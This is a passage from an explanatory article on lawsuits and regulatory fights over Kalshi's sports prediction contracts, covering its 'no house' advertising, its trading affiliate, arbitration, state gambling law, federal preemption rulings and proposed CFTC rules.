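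The deception claim under section 349 depends most on the affiliate. Even if the users prove that "peer-to-peer" was misleading, they may struggle to show what it cost them. Ann would have lost the same $52 to Ben as to Kalshi Trading. She could argue that she would not have bet if she had known about the affiliate, or that the affiliate charged her more than another seller would have. The second argument would require records of individual trades, and would probably work best in thin markets where the affiliate had no competition.

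### Kalshi's response and the rulings so far

Kalshi first responded in public. Within days, Lopes Lara posted her figures for Kalshi Trading's sports business and said the firm was not profitable. Neither point addresses the accusation that the advertising was misleading.

Kalshi planned to first ask the court for private arbitration. *Stipulation to Consolidate Actions and Set Scheduling Deadlines* (2026) sets out the timetable agreed by the two sides, which Judge Jennifer Rochon approved on 9 February. She also merged *Pelayo* with *Hallman* and *Yee*, the first of these suits, filed in October 2025. The combined case is called *In re Kalshi Sports Prediction Market Litigation*.

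In March, the parties agreed to add a fourth case, *Jennings*, which also names Susquehanna as a defendant. Naming Susquehanna matters under laws that let a loser sue only the winner, because an outside market maker wins many of the bets that Kalshi Trading doesn't. The parties' second stipulation (2026) gave Kalshi until 5 May to request arbitration and until 25 June to file its last arguments on the request. If the judge denies the request, Kalshi has another 45 days to respond to the users' complaint.

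A federal judge in Illinois sent a similar class action to New York in April, as Perera (2026) reported in *Illinois Judge Sends Kalshi Gambling Suit To New York*. These orders determine where and in what sequence courts will hear the claims, but not whether the claims are true. No decision on Kalshi's request for arbitration appears to have become public by early December.

Robinhood has already lost a similar request in a separate suit. According to *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit* (Tupikova, 2026), a judge ruled on 25 November that the company's arbitration clause does not cover claims about sports event contracts. The ruling gives Kalshi's users some encouragement, but Judge Rochon has to interpret Kalshi's customer agreement, not Robinhood's.

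The decision could affect how much the public learns about Kalshi Trading. If the case stays in court, the users' lawyers can demand trade records that include account names and use them to calculate how often the affiliate bet against users and how much it earned. Some of that evidence might become public before a trial. If the case goes to arbitration, the arbitrators could review the same records privately.

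### The house in state gambling law

States that allow sports betting let a company be the house. According to the *Pelayo* complaint, New York awarded ten-year licences to nine mobile sportsbooks in December 2021 and taxes them at 51%. A licensed sportsbook openly takes the other side of every bet. In return, it has to keep minors out. The state runs a self-exclusion program for people who want to stop gambling and spends part of the tax on help with gambling problems.

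State law therefore treats the operator's conflict of interest differently than federal derivatives law does. A sportsbook's customer knows that the company profits when she loses, and the state controls who may run such a business and how. The CFTC's core principles are written for an exchange that runs a fair market for others, so the exchange has to manage the conflict created by an affiliate that profits from users' losses.

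The claim that an exchange has no house is also a legal argument. If customers trade only with one another, the exchange can argue that it is more like a stock market than a sportsbook. That is harder to argue if an affiliate bets against customers. But New York defines sports wagering to include betting "by any system or method of wagering", and it requires a licence to make a betting platform available. Neither rule depends on who takes the other side of a bet. Kalshi would therefore gain little under them by proving that a customer bought from another customer rather than from its affiliate, Kalshi Trading.

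California law distinguishes between types of game. In a "banking game", the house plays against everyone, much as in the federal rules on tribal casinos. In a "percentage game", it takes a share of the bets but doesn't play. The users accuse Kalshi of running banking games through its market makers and percentage games through its fees. If the court accepts that Kalshi's fees make its contracts percentage games, the users don't need to prove that it also runs banking games.

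### How states have argued against the exchanges

Users' lawyers have made the market-maker argument more directly than some states have. In the *Josephson v Kalshi* complaint, which relies on Illinois law, they argue that market makers "employ the same business model as the sportsbooks" that Illinois regulates, and conclude that Kalshi's customers bet against the house as they would in a casino. This argument treats every market maker as the house, including outside firms whose profits don't go to Kalshi.

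Wisconsin's case against Kalshi, Robinhood and Coinbase does not depend on the companies betting against their users. In its complaint, the Wisconsin Department of Justice describes contracts that buyers and sellers trade with each other, and says the companies collect a fee on every bet "akin to a casino's rake at a poker table." Poker players bet against each other, not against a house, so Wisconsin's comparison accepts much of Kalshi's account of its own business.

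This means Wisconsin doesn't have to find out which trades Kalshi Trading made, and it can use the same argument against a broker such as Robinhood. A case that depended on the affiliate might fail for every trade in which an outside firm or another customer was the seller.

Arkansas sued Kalshi over its sports contracts in November 2026, saying that most of the company's business "is not a risk management tool; it is a pocket-sized bookie," as Law360's *Ark. Calls Kalshi 'Pocket-Sized Bookie' In Latest State Action* reports. "Bookie" suggests that Kalshi takes the other side of bets, but the contrast with risk management is about how customers use the contracts, since someone who bets on Dallas for fun isn't managing a risk no matter who sells the contract.

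In a lawsuit filed in June, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses the exchange of running an online sports betting operation "in concert with other Kalshi entities" and without a state licence. Treating the companies as one business could help the state get around their formal separation. But the alleged offence is operating without a licence, which Kalshi could commit even if it closed its trading firm.

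A Massachusetts judge found that the affiliate keeps both Yes and No available. This statement, which Rose cited, is the closest thing to a judicial finding on the affiliate, but it doesn't establish how many bets the affiliate took, whether it made money on them or whether it received any special treatment.

### Whose rules apply

Kalshi's main defence against the states is that federal law overrides theirs, a doctrine known as preemption. ElHachem (2026), in *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands*, identifies two questions: whether a sports contract is a swap under the Commodity Exchange Act, and whether the Act prevents a state from applying its gambling laws to such a contract on a CFTC-registered exchange.

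On 6 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld, by 2–1, a preliminary injunction that stops New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts while the case continues. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the judges based this on the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. ElHachem stresses that the court found only that Kalshi had "a reasonable chance, or probability, of winning", and sent the case back to a lower court for a full decision.

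Other federal courts have ruled for the states. On 7 July, Judge Torres of the Southern District of New York refused to stop the New York State Gaming Commission from enforcing state law against Kalshi, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. She assumed without deciding that the contracts were swaps, as DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Loses Bid to Block New York Sports Prediction Market Enforcement* explains, but still found that Kalshi was not entitled to an injunction.

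On 10 August, a Connecticut federal court rejected Kalshi's arguments on almost every question and held that the state could enforce its sports betting laws, according to O'Boyle (2026) in *Judge Rejects Every Major Kalshi Argument In Comprehensive Ruling Against Sports Contracts*. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin denied the CFTC an injunction against Wisconsin because the agency had not shown that it was likely to win (*Order Denying Motions*).

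The consequences for Ann would depend on where she lives. In New Jersey, the Third Circuit's ruling leaves Kalshi under the CFTC's rules, so Kalshi Trading may sell to her as long as the exchange meets its federal duties. In Connecticut, the state may treat the same sale as unlicensed sports betting. A queue rule or a separate computer system for the affiliate would not address the lack of a license. A licensed sportsbook could take her bet there without putting anyone else's orders first.

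This makes it hard for an exchange to follow both sets of rules, because customers in different states trade through one order book. Arnold & Porter's *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026) counts dozens of pending cases in more than 20 states, brought by or against state officials, tribes, exchanges and federal agencies.

The largest case is New York's $36 billion suit against Kalshi, filed on 31 July. The CFTC and the Justice Department had already sued the state in April over its actions against prediction markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Sues New York to Assert Prediction Market Oversight* (2026). In August, the CFTC issued an emergency order requiring Kalshi to continue business as usual even if the state won a restraining order against it, according to Law360's *CFTC Moves To Shield Kalshi From NY Lawsuit*.

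New York's case continued after the emergency order. In November, a federal judge sent it back to state court, which settles only where the case belongs, according to Tupikova's *Kalshi Loses Bid to Keep New York's Suit in Federal Court* (2026). ReadWrite's *CFTC loses second bid to shield Kalshi* (2026) reported that by 23 November, two federal judges had declined to protect Kalshi from the state's enforcement action, and a state judge was considering an order that could reach beyond New York. The courts had not yet decided whether the contracts are legal under New York law.

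To strengthen its position, the CFTC also proposed a rule in October that would confirm its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture by treating event contracts as swaps. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal as a way to affirm that prediction markets are outside states' authority. In November, most state attorneys general asked the agency to withdraw it.

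A final rule would help Kalshi most in courts that doubt whether a sports contract is a swap. It would help less with a judge who reasons like Torres, who assumed that sports contracts are swaps and still ruled against Kalshi. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

In November 2024, two months before it began offering sports contracts in earnest, Kalshi wrote in a brief that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets." The *Pelayo* complaint quotes this against the company. Kalshi filed the brief in its case against the CFTC over election contracts, so the brief doesn't decide whether states may regulate sports contracts. But it may cause trouble for Kalshi, which now says federal law protects its sports contracts.

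### "No house" as an advertising claim

Exchanges will probably continue to face claims about their advertising even if courts decide that federal law governs their contracts, according to Steptoe's *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation*. Massachusetts and Kentucky have already added consumer-protection claims to their gambling cases, including allegations of misleading product descriptions.

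A court would first ask whether a slogan is a factual statement or only "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable customer would rely on it. Steptoe describes a New Jersey case in which a federal judge let claims about DraftKings' "risk-free" bets go ahead but dismissed claims about its "no sweat" bets because that phrase was puffery. "No house" seems closer to "risk-free", because it is a specific claim about how the business works. Kalshi used the phrase to promote its sports contracts when it launched them in January 2025. Kalshi Trading had by then been trading on the exchange for more than three years.

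Kalshi could reply that "no house" means no single company takes every bet, which is a reasonable reading and true of busy markets. Mansour's statement to the *New York Times* that "Kalshi doesn't win when our customers lose" would be harder to defend, because it leaves out the affiliate's winnings. The similar line in the company's FAQ leaves them out too.

Two earlier challenges to Kalshi's marketing did not settle who users are betting against. In one, three California tribes sued Kalshi for offering and advertising gambling on tribal land. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to stop it in the November 2025 *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The case concerned whether Kalshi could lawfully offer and promote its contracts there, not who took the other side.

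In June 2026, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, said it would refer Kalshi to state attorneys general and other authorities because the company did not take part in an inquiry. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Kalshi to Regulatory Authorities* (2026), the inquiry dealt with "material connections", meaning payments and other ties between a company and the people who promote it. The referral is not a finding that Kalshi's advertising was false.

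The CFTC proposed its own marketing rules on 3 December 2026 for prediction markets and other derivatives markets that serve ordinary customers. According to AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026), the rules would also cover incentive programs, direct access to clearinghouses and the protection of customers' property. *CFTC Proposes Tighter Rules for Prediction Market Trading* (Mitic, 2026) connects the proposal with the growing number of people who trade directly on these markets. The public will have 60 days to comment after the notice appears in the Federal Register.

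The proposal would also make exchanges liable for marketing by third parties, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges*. Exchanges could then be responsible for advertisements by paid promoters. The *Pelayo* complaint describes promotion by influencers and by a betting site that offered sign-up bonuses for Kalshi.

Whether the rules would cover the "no house" slogan depends on their standard for misleading statements. A general requirement that marketing be accurate could cover it if an affiliate trades on the exchange, but Kalshi could still argue that the words refer only to the exchange company. A rule that bans specific claims would cover the slogan only if it listed it. None of the measures in AiSeek's summary specifically addresses who takes the other side of a trade. The CFTC's July proposal addresses that more directly because customers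 would see a notice about the affiliate before they traded, regardless of the advertising.
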